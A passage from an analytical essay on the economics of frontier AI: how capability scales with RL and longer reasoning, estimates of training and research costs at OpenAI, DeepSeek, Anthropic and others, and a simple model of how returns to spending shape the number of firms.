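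Progress has been faster than both dates implied. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month of about 170 hours in the second half of 2027. The forecast assumed that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits the pace of discovery. METR assessed progress at Anthropic in October and concluded, according to Mowshowitz, that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the company's recent acceleration. These systems need compute too, so spending may still limit progress, but that compute is used to run models and is not counted in the size of a training run.

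Forecasters also take a risk when they extend the link between the index and the horizon. Naam found that estimates based on index scores were 33 and 41 times too long for work inside OpenAI and Google. Because the link is exponential, a small error on the index becomes a large one in hours. If the estimates used a curve as steep as the 2025 formula, a 40-fold gap corresponds to an error of only one unit on the index, about two years of progress at the old rate. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolated.

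OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, released about six months apart in 2025, illustrate the problem. On the 2025 scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. At the average Llama slope of 0.168, gaining those 0.56 units from compute alone would take 28 times as much compute. Even at the steepest slope, it would take 16 times as much.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but the cost makes such a jump very unlikely. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the hardware of GPT-4, as tmychow estimates, its training cost roughly $630 million. Sixteen times that is about $10 billion, twice what Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI spent on all research and development in the four months before GPT-5. An analyst who knew only the release dates and the scores would have attributed the gain to a much larger training run.

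GPT-4.5 was a very large model that answered directly, whereas GPT-5 could reason at length before answering. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini came out before GPT-4.5 and scored slightly higher, at 2.16. Ho and colleagues found that every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. These models gained their extra capability largely from reinforcement learning and from the compute they use while answering.

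## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning follow the same curve

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning both show roughly logarithmic returns over the ranges researchers have tested. RL seems to improve performance less for each tenfold increase in compute, and it may reach a limit that more compute cannot raise. Longer reasoning improves performance more, but the developer pays for it on every question, so adding customers does not lower the cost per answer.

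### Two formulas for RL

Researchers usually measure progress in RL by the pass rate, the share of problems that a model solves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed that it follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

In the log-sigmoid law, R is the pass rate after the developer has used an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

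Other researchers use a simpler, log-linear law:

R = R₀ + B × log(C/Cref)

The letters mean slightly different things here. Cref is any convenient reference amount of compute, R₀ is the pass rate at that amount, and B is the gain in pass rate each time compute grows by a fixed factor. The log-linear law must eventually fail because it has no ceiling, and no model can solve more than 100 per cent of the problems.

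The log-linear law is what the log-sigmoid law looks like from the middle of the curve. If x stands for ln(C/Cmid), the log-sigmoid law says that the model has made 1/(1 + e^(−Bx)) of its possible gain. Near x = 0 this is almost a straight line, 1/2 + Bx/4, so

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (1/2 + (B/4) × ln(C/Cmid))

which is a log-linear law with a slope of (A − R₀)B/4. The table compares the two for a model that solves 20 per cent of problems before RL and has a ceiling of 60 per cent and a B of 1.

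| RL compute as a multiple of Cmid | Pass rate, log-sigmoid | Pass rate, log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 17% |
| 0.33 | 30% | 29% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 51% |
| 10 | 56% | 63% |
| 100 | 60% | 86% |

Between a third of Cmid and three times Cmid, the log-linear and log-sigmoid formulas differ by about one point, which is less than the noise in most training runs. A developer with data from that range alone could not tell whether a ceiling was close. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more compute, because going from 10 to 100 times Cmid adds 23 points under the log-linear formula and 3 under the log-sigmoid.

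### What the experiments found

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-back problems. In the largest run, they fitted the log-sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly forecast the pass rate up to 100,000. They did the same for a larger model, forecasting from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These forecasts extend to only two to three times the GPU-hours used to fit the curve, while developers think in factors of ten.

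The ceiling depended on the method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52 to 61 per cent. Some other changes helped the model reach its ceiling sooner without raising it. Methods that did best with little compute could fall behind with more. A firm with a poor method therefore can't catch up just by spending more on RL. It might raise the ceiling with a larger model or different training problems, since both are fixed in the formula.

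Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the log-linear and log-sigmoid laws. They trained one copy of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, each with an average R² above 0.99, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the added steps, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the copy trained on both subjects flattened as the log-sigmoid law predicts. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but less so for coding and planning.

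Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation for the curve's shape. In their simplified model of RL, a language model picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and training makes it more likely to pick one that works. They prove that both laws approximate this process with an error below 1 per cent over a limited range, in which the chance of picking a good strategy rises by up to 30 percentage points. The proof covers one training problem at a time and assumes that the model's skill at carrying out a strategy has stopped improving, so it explains why the curve looks straight for a while but not how long it stays straight.

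A third formula fits about as well. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 63 models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The share of problems their models got wrong fell as a power of RL compute, as prediction error does in pre-training. Their R² was also above 0.99, and the formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models too. Larger models learned faster per unit of compute, but this advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters.

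All three formulas fit well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any of them. Khatri and colleagues preferred the S-curve because power-law fits were less stable in their experiments. The formulas' predictions differ in the range a firm enters when it multiplies its RL budget by ten, and the published tests hardly reach that range.

### How pre-training affects the slope

RL starts from a pre-trained model, and a better starting model gains more from it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, because a program can check every move and small models play reasonably well. They pre-trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with RL, testing 36 combinations of pre-training and RL.

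The pass rate rose in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute before it flattened. The slope was steeper for models pre-trained on more games, and grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of pre-training data. The pre-trained model's prediction error also predicted very accurately how well it would play after a given amount of RL. In the resulting formula, the logarithm of pre-training data multiplies the logarithm of RL compute, so increasing both raises the pass rate by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone, which favours firms that can afford both.

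For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the budget for RL rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues found the same link between pre-training and RL when they trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematics. But their models are much smaller than commercial ones, and they caution that the pattern holds only while the tests remain hard enough for the models.

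### What the companies report

The companies' own reports concern much larger models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which Cheng and colleagues cite for the log-linear law, reported that the new model's pass rate on its training problems and the share of them it solved at least once in 16 attempts both grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Accuracy on unseen problems also improved smoothly, but Meta claimed log-linear growth only for the training problems.

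Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reported log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, with charts for contest mathematics, competitive programming and the repair of real software. Microsoft AI trained the model without distillation from other companies' models, so the gains did not come from copying a stronger model's reasoning. Both companies chose runs that had worked well enough to publish.

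Amodei's claim that Anthropic sees log-linear gains on many kinds of RL task is broader than either company's, but he gave no figures. He made it in February 2026, just after Patel told him that nobody had published a scaling law for RL. Khatri and colleagues had published one four months earlier, but it doesn't show that a single curve covers every kind of task, which is closer to Amodei's claim.

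The value of these gains depends on whether training in one subject helps in others. Amodei expects RL to repeat the history of pre-training, with models generalising from a broad enough range of tasks, so Anthropic doesn't need to teach every skill through RL. However, Tan and colleagues found almost no improvement outside mathematics, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training changed the performance of the Qwen model and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many other tasks.

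These experiments trained on only one or two subjects, so they cannot refute a claim about very broad training. If Amodei is wrong, a company will have to scale up training separately for each profession it wants to serve, and smaller firms could specialise. If he is right, the companies with the broadest training will lead in most fields at once.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better when it writes more of them. Ord's chart in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* shows that the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it used. Since accuracy cannot pass 100 per cent, this trend too must be the middle of an S-curve. Ord had warned in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis can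 make such returns look better than they are.

Ord then estimated how much of the improvement from reasoning models came from RL and how much from the extra tokens. He assumed that Anthropic had built Sonnet 3.7 by applying RL to the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He measured how far the older model fell below Sonnet 3.7's line at the same number of tokens and attributed this gap to RL. He attributed the rest, which came from reasoning for up to 30 times as long, to inference.

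| Test | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of a school mathematics test | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice mathematics olympiad | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These figures come from one pair of models. If Anthropic also improved the underlying model in other ways, the benefit of RL would be even smaller. But the split between RL and longer reasoning depends partly on how the gain is counted, because the earlier model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord agrees that RL taught Sonnet 3.7 to do so. His figures measure how much of the gain customers have to pay for each time they use the model, but they understate how much the gain depended on RL.

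Extra reasoning doesn't always help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using more compute to answer a question. A model can extend one line of reasoning, but then it may never recover from an early mistake. It can write many complete answers and choose one by a vote or a check, but a flawed check becomes more likely to pick a wrong answer as the number of candidates grows. It can also search, dropping unpromising lines of reasoning before finishing them. Hariri and colleagues therefore do not assume that performance rises steadily with compute.

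Larger models do not necessarily need fewer tokens either. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five DeepSeek models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on simple problems of adjustable length. On addition, the smallest model could typically handle sums of about 26 numbers and the largest about 364. Correct answers to longer problems took more tokens, but the number of tokens depended little on the size of the model. A larger model does more calculation per token, so each correct answer would normally cost more to produce.

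### How much RL is worth in reasoning

In an October 2025 essay, Ord estimated that ten times as much RL compute improves a model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long. He based this mainly on two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, longer reasoning raised the score on a difficult school mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 per cent, while more RL raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The gain from RL was roughly half as large, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute to match the gain from reasoning. Ten times as much RL therefore improves a model about as much as √10, or about 3.2, times as much reasoning.

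Ord checked the estimate against OpenAI's later models. With o3, the company extended the RL curve to a 10,000-fold range, over which the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent. That is 15.5 points for each tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 points on the o1 chart. He assumed that o3 had received about ten times as much RL as o1, and found that o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match it. Similarly, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on software and science tests. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI had not said how much RL GPT-5 received, so this comparison is weak support.

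Ord also compared both with pre-training. Earlier research suggested that using 100 times the training compute, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute. He estimated that matching this improvement with RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

Despite such poor returns, scaling up RL was still worthwhile while it used only a small share of training compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Using ten times as much RL compute would have raised the total by about a third. The table shows how this advantage disappears as RL grows, with pre-training held fixed.

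| RL compute, as a share of pre-training compute | Total after ten times as much RL, relative to before |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company's RL compute had already caught up with its pre-training compute. Ord thought the other leading labs were not far behind.

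Ord's factor of three is a rough estimate. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so he had to infer their range, and most of the evidence comes from one company and one contest. He acknowledges that comparing models that differ in more than RL credits RL with gains from other improvements, which would make its true value lower than he estimated. The chess experiments suggest its value could instead be higher, since RL's slope rose with pre-training. Better methods also change the curve. An estimate from OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 may therefore not hold for a lab with a stronger pre-trained model or a better way of doing RL.

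### Paying once or paying on every use

Ord points out that a company cannot make up the cost of longer reasoning in volume, as it can with the cost of training.

Suppose a lab has spent $100 million on RL for a model. By Ord's estimate, spending another $900 million, for ten times the total, would improve the model as much as letting it use three times as many tokens on every question, which would triple the cost of answering.

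| Cost of answering questions over the model's life | Extra cost of ten times the RL | Extra cost of three times the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $900 million | $200 million |
| $450 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $5 billion | $900 million | $10 billion |

A lab with few customers should choose longer reasoning, and a lab with many should choose more RL. Meta expected to serve billions of people with Muse Spark, so it penalized the model for long reasoning during RL. On some tests, including contest mathematics, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. RL can therefore remove some of the recurring cost that Ord describes. Developers can also train a new model on the best answers an older one reached through long reasoning.

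Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that the cost per task may be rising because the tasks are getting bigger. Suppose one model costs $3 to do an hour-long job that would cost $100 if a person did it, and its successor costs $30 to do a ten-hour job. The cost is ten times higher, but still 3 per cent of the cost of a person. Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that raise the cost relative to a person's, because only those bring AI closer to being too expensive to use. It suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, though it illustrates the argument with invented data. It also thinks the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did use much more compute relative to human cost.

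The analysis of METR's data supports Redwood Research's position. It estimated that successful AI work costs about 3 per cent of what the human work costs, with no upward trend. Customers may therefore be willing to pay for long reasoning. But the developer gains no economy of scale from it, because the second customer's ten-hour job uses as much compute as the first's.

Longer reasoning therefore weakens the case for natural monopoly. If two firms each spent $50 billion on training and $50 billion on answering questions, merging and training one model would save $50 billion of their combined $200 billion, or 25 per cent. If every answer took three times as much compute, they would spend $400 billion between them, and the merger would save only 12.5 per cent.

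Longer reasoning also gives followers a way to compete. Ord estimates that a lab with a tenth of the leader's RL compute, but an equally good pre-trained model, could match the leader's answers by using about three times as many tokens. To charge the same for each answer, it would have to sell its tokens at about a third of the leader's price. Moonshot set K3's price at half that of OpenAI's leading model, so K3's answers would still cost more if they needed three times as many tokens.

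## What it costs to build a frontier model

Two correct estimates of a model's cost can differ by a factor of 20 because they include different things. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run, which produced the released model, cost about $40 million. Including OpenAI's earlier experiments brings the hardware cost to about $90 million. Researchers' pay made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total development cost for the four models examined in detail, so GPT-4 probably cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. None of these figures includes the cost of data.

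tmychow used $63 million for GPT-4, while Goldstein and Salib wrote of more than $100 million, because the figures differ in scope. The largest sums matter most for the argument about consolidation, since a newcomer has to pay for failed experiments and obtain chips as well as complete one successful run.

### The final run and the hardware behind it

Cottier and colleagues calculated the hardware cost of each run as the value the hardware lost during it. Chips lose value because newer ones do more calculation per dollar, and the researchers assumed a loss of about 28 per cent a year. At that rate, a three-month run on new chips uses up about 8 per cent of their purchase price, and the owner can use the chips for something else afterwards. The $800 million covers chips, servers and networking equipment but not the building that houses them.

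A simpler method multiplies the hours of chip use by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. Its estimates were about twice as high on average, partly because large developers own their chips or negotiate lower rates. Both methods showed the same trend. Across 41 models that were among the ten largest when released, the cost of the final training run grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9.

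Newer estimates mostly use rental prices. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3. The uncertainty is large even for a well-studied run like GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost by assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends multiply to $130 million and the high ends to $1.2 billion, though the true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme.

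### Experiments cost more than final runs

Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data with existing models and trains models that it never releases. Journalists reported that OpenAI's 2024 accounts showed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts 2024 research compute at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released over roughly the following year cost about $500 million combined.

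Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), disclosed their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with the likely cost of training each company's released models. It estimates the training cost by dividing the FLOP in each run by the FLOP a chip actually performs in an hour, which is well below its advertised speed, and multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price.

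| Company | Research compute | Share for final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. The MiniMax result also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, although that figure is too low because the research total still includes work on them. The data cover only three companies and the error ranges are wide, so the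 safest conclusion is that experiments cost several times as much as final runs at all three.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of compute may differ. Chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs but stay busy during a final training run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on the final run.

Staff are the other large research expense. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But compute spending has grown faster than payroll. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for training models, $2.7 billion for running them, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Compute cost more than all other expenses combined at Anthropic, MiniMax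 and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

Budgets have kept rising. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and that it split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. Its research compute in 2025 therefore cost roughly $8 billion, which is consistent with the $8.5 billion that Sevilla and colleagues give for serving users that year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses reached $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the figure for a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Google reports the cost of its models as part of Alphabet's accounts, so the best estimate for a Google model is still the one Cottier and colleagues made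 for Gemini Ultra.

| Model or company | Year | Estimate | Method | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million | Hardware's loss of value, plus energy (Cottier and colleagues) | Final run |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | $30 million | The same (Cottier and colleagues) | Final run |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | $5.4 million | Training-cost database (Du) | Final run |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | $340 million | Training-cost database (Du) | Final run |
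| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | Press reports of accounts (Epoch AI) | All research compute, no staff |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $8 billion | Half of estimated compute spending (Epoch AI) | All research compute, no staff |
| Z.ai | 2024–25 | $216 million | Share prospectus (Denain and Wu) | All research compute from outside suppliers |
| MiniMax | 2024–25 | $141 million | Share prospectus (Denain and Wu) | All research compute |
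| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | Press reports of accounts (Epoch AI) | Training models |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Share prospectus (EconoTimes) | All compute and infrastructure |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $800 million | Purchase prices (Cottier and colleagues) | Chips, servers and networking |

### What DeepSeek's figures leave out

DeepSeek's widely cited training costs are about $5.6 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1, the reasoning model it built from V3. The V3 figure is the chip time of the final run multiplied by an assumed rental price, and it is close to Du's estimate. It is a fair price for that run, but it excludes earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, data and the purchase of the chips.

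The $294,000 figure for R1 is narrower still, since it covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, including V3's training, which would cost about $6.5 million at V3's price per FLOP. A company could repeat the work for $294,000 only by starting from V3, which anyone can download, and DeepSeek would then have paid for most of the model.

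If DeepSeek used the same share of its research compute on final runs as MiniMax and Z.ai did, the research behind V3's $5.6 million run would have cost $25 million to $46 million in compute. A hundred researchers on DeepSeek's junior salaries would add $10 million to $20 million a year. These are guesses, but they give a better idea of what V3 cost to develop than the cost of the final run alone. They are still far below the American labs' budgets.

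Many comparisons set the cost of DeepSeek's final training run against an American lab's whole budget. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 900 times the cost of V3's final run, but GPT-4.5's final run cost 63 times as much as V3's. Du attributes the 63-fold gap to V3's architecture, in which only a small part of the model works on each token, because American and Chinese developers paid about the same per FLOP. The architecture certainly helped, but GPT-4.5 also took about 115 times as much computation, and OpenAI chose to build a much bigger model, so the gap reflects that choice as well as DeepSeek's efficiency.

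### Data

Cottier and colleagues left data out of their estimates, which mattered little when developers could copy most of their data from the web for free. Publishers now charge for it. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, was worth a reported $250 million over five years. Taking text without permission can cost even more. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over its use of pirated books in training, according to besthub.dev's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation*. That is more than a third of what Anthropic spent on training models in 2025, though it should be a one-time expense.

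Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data. Developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems and judge answers, and engineers to build training environments. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes five hours to write and check each problem, a set as large as the 48,000 mathematics problems in Cheng and colleagues' experiment would cost $24 million, more than four times the cost of V3's final run. Press reports in September 2025 said that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

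Unlike compute, this kind of data can be used to train several models, so a company that frequently releases models spreads the cost across them. A lab may still have to buy new data for each profession if skills transfer between subjects as poorly as the RL experiments suggest.

Companies behind the frontier can train their models more cheaply on the answers of a stronger model. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. At $30 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's leading model in the summer of 2026, 4 billion tokens would cost $120,000 and 100 billion would cost $3 million.

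### The forecasts of $1 billion and $10 billion runs

In April 2024 Amodei said that a single training run would cost close to $1 billion that year, and that runs of up to $10 billion would follow within two years. Cottier and colleagues extended their trend and expected the first $1 billion run by the start of 2027.

Amodei's dates were probably too early. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in the middle of 2024, and Du estimates that it cost about a third of $1 billion. That is close to the trend, which implies about $430 million at rental prices for a model released in early 2025. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, but Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. Goldstein and Salib's figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5 is therefore probably too high for the final run, although it is too low for all the research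 behind it.

Developers haven't disclosed what their 2026 training runs cost, but their budgets allow a rough check. If OpenAI put half of its $50 billion of compute into research and a tenth of that into final runs, as in 2024, it would have $2.5 billion for all the models it released. That is more than enough for a $1 billion run, so the first one has probably taken place, close to the date Cottier and colleagues gave. A $10 billion run would take 40 per cent of the research compute, which is possible but would be a sharp change from how OpenAI has divided its spending.

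The forecasts predicted total spending better than the cost of single runs. Research budgets passed $1 billion years ago and are now well past $10 billion at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the companies building AI data centres together invest nearly $1 trillion a year, several times what tmychow expected a single 2028 model to require. A company that can finance a $1 billion run may still be unable to afford the rest of the research, which costs nine times as much.

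### Anthropic's filings

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 and its amended version of 2 November gave the fullest public accounts of a frontier developer. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and about 12 times the figure a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. As a result, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million, its first according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, to an operating loss of $567 million.

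Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts. Amodei had said that a company that underestimates demand makes a profit, because serving customers takes chips away from research. Anthropic bought extra chips instead, so the shortage raised its costs. The loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

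The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but about $21.9 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar financing, which rose in value along with the company. The net loss is therefore almost useless as a measure of what it costs to build models.

Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About half, $447.5 billion, is due by 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some contracts can be canceled and others depend on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, and together these make up $213.8 billion of the total. Other contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Agreements without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

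The $895 billion will pay for many generations of models and for serving customers, who should bring in revenue. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of this in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue, annualized, is about $68 billion, so if revenue stopped growing, these payments would take all of it and leave nothing for salaries. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of such payments. After that, as Williams writes, it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

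Amodei's condition for profit is that the share of compute spent on training must stay below the gross margin. This assumes that a company can choose how much compute to buy each year, but Anthropic has now committed to purchases many years ahead. These commitments may protect Anthropic while demand grows, because a competitor would struggle to match them, but they would become a burden if customers left.

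### Compute and dollars

The formula K = a ln(ES) treats spending and compute as the same thing. To separate them, let p be the price of a unit of compute, so that a budget S buys S/p of it. Then

K = a ln(ES/p)

At any one moment, if companies pay the same price for compute, returns are logarithmic in dollars just as they are in compute, so ten times the budget buys 10 points on the worked example's scale. This holds even when part of the budget goes to experiments, as long as that share is the same for large and small budgets. If a lab with ten times the money spent a larger share on experiments, its final run would be less than ten times as big, and it would gain less than 10 points unless the experiments produced better methods.

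A company that pays twice as much as its rival for compute ends up only 3 points behind in capability on the same budget. But it would have to double its spending to catch up, which at Anthropic's scale means billions of dollars a quarter. Prices may also rise when the largest buyers all expand at once, and then ten times the money buys less than ten times the compute.

Over several years, the price of compute, p, falls and the efficiency of training methods, E, rises. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a dollar buys about 38 per cent more chip performance each year. A company with a constant budget would gain 1.4 points a year from this, and nearly 5 more points a year from better methods.

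A chart of capability against spending over time makes the returns to spending look much better than they are, because chips and methods improve as spending grows. The cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year, while effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, adding 10.8 points annually. At those rates, a company's spending rises tenfold in about 2.6 years, and its models gain 28 points. A rival with the same chips and methods but a constant budget would gain 18 points in that time, so the tenfold increase in spending accounts for only 10.

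## How the value of a capability gain decides the number of firms

The logarithmic formula relates a firm's capability to its spending, but how much the firm chooses to spend also depends on how much revenue that capability brings in. Two industries with the same formula could end up with one firm or with dozens, depending on how much more customers pay for a better model and how readily they switch to it.

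### From points to revenue

Suppose that each equal gain in capability multiplies revenue by the same factor. Then revenue is R = A e^(bK), where A reflects the size of the market and b how strongly buyers value a gain. Revenue here means what is left after the cost of serving customers. Since K = a ln S, this becomes

R = A S^θ, where θ = ab

Theta (θ) is the percentage by which revenue rises when spending on the model rises by 1 per cent. On the worked example's scale, spending ten times as much adds 10 points. Those 10 points multiply revenue by about 3.2 if θ is 0.5, and by 10 if θ is 1. Brock's objection to measuring intelligence does not affect θ, because a scale with twice as many points would double a and halve b.

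The firm's profit is A S^θ − S. Spending more pays until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar, which happens when θA S^(θ−1) = 1. Multiplying both sides by S gives

S = θR

If θ is below 1, a firm therefore does best to spend the fraction θ of its revenue on its model. With a θ of 0.3 and revenue of $100 billion, it should spend $30 billion and keep the rest.

If θ is exactly 1, each dollar earns A dollars no matter how much the firm has already spent, so the firm should spend all it can raise when A is above 1 and nothing when A is below 1. If θ is above 1, the return per dollar grows with the budget. At a θ of 1.5, a firm with ten times its rival's budget earns about 32 times the revenue, or 3.2 times as much per dollar. Until a firm runs out of customers, only the supply of capital limits its spending, and the firm with the most capital is likely to be the only one left.

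When θ is below 1, the best outlay still grows with the size of the market, A, and more than proportionally. At a θ of 0.5, doubling A quadruples the best outlay. Better methods also raise it, because they increase E in the revenue formula A(ES)^θ. If E triples in a year and θ is 0.5, the best outlay triples too, even if the market has not grown.

Exponentially growing investment can therefore be profitable without the super-exponential value that Altman described in *Three Observations*. If value is super-exponential, θ keeps rising and eventually passes 1. If Altman's claim were about one firm's revenue, it would suggest a single winner, which fits badly with his comparison of AI to the transistor. But he was writing about value to society, and customers may keep most of that value.

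### Dividing a fixed amount of compute

Amodei's claim that a firm would spend neither 5 nor 95 per cent of its compute on training depends on θ too. Suppose a firm has an amount of compute C, uses a share f for training, and can sell everything it serves at a price proportional to the model's quality. If quality grows as (fC)^θ, revenue is proportional to (1 − f) f^θ, which is highest when

f = θ / (1 + θ)

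Amodei's half-and-half firm is a special case that requires a θ of 1. A θ of 0.25 gives training a 20 per cent share, and a θ of 2 gives it 67 per cent. Any θ between about 0.05 and 19 keeps the share between 5 and 95 per cent, so Amodei is right about the extremes almost regardless of what buyers want.

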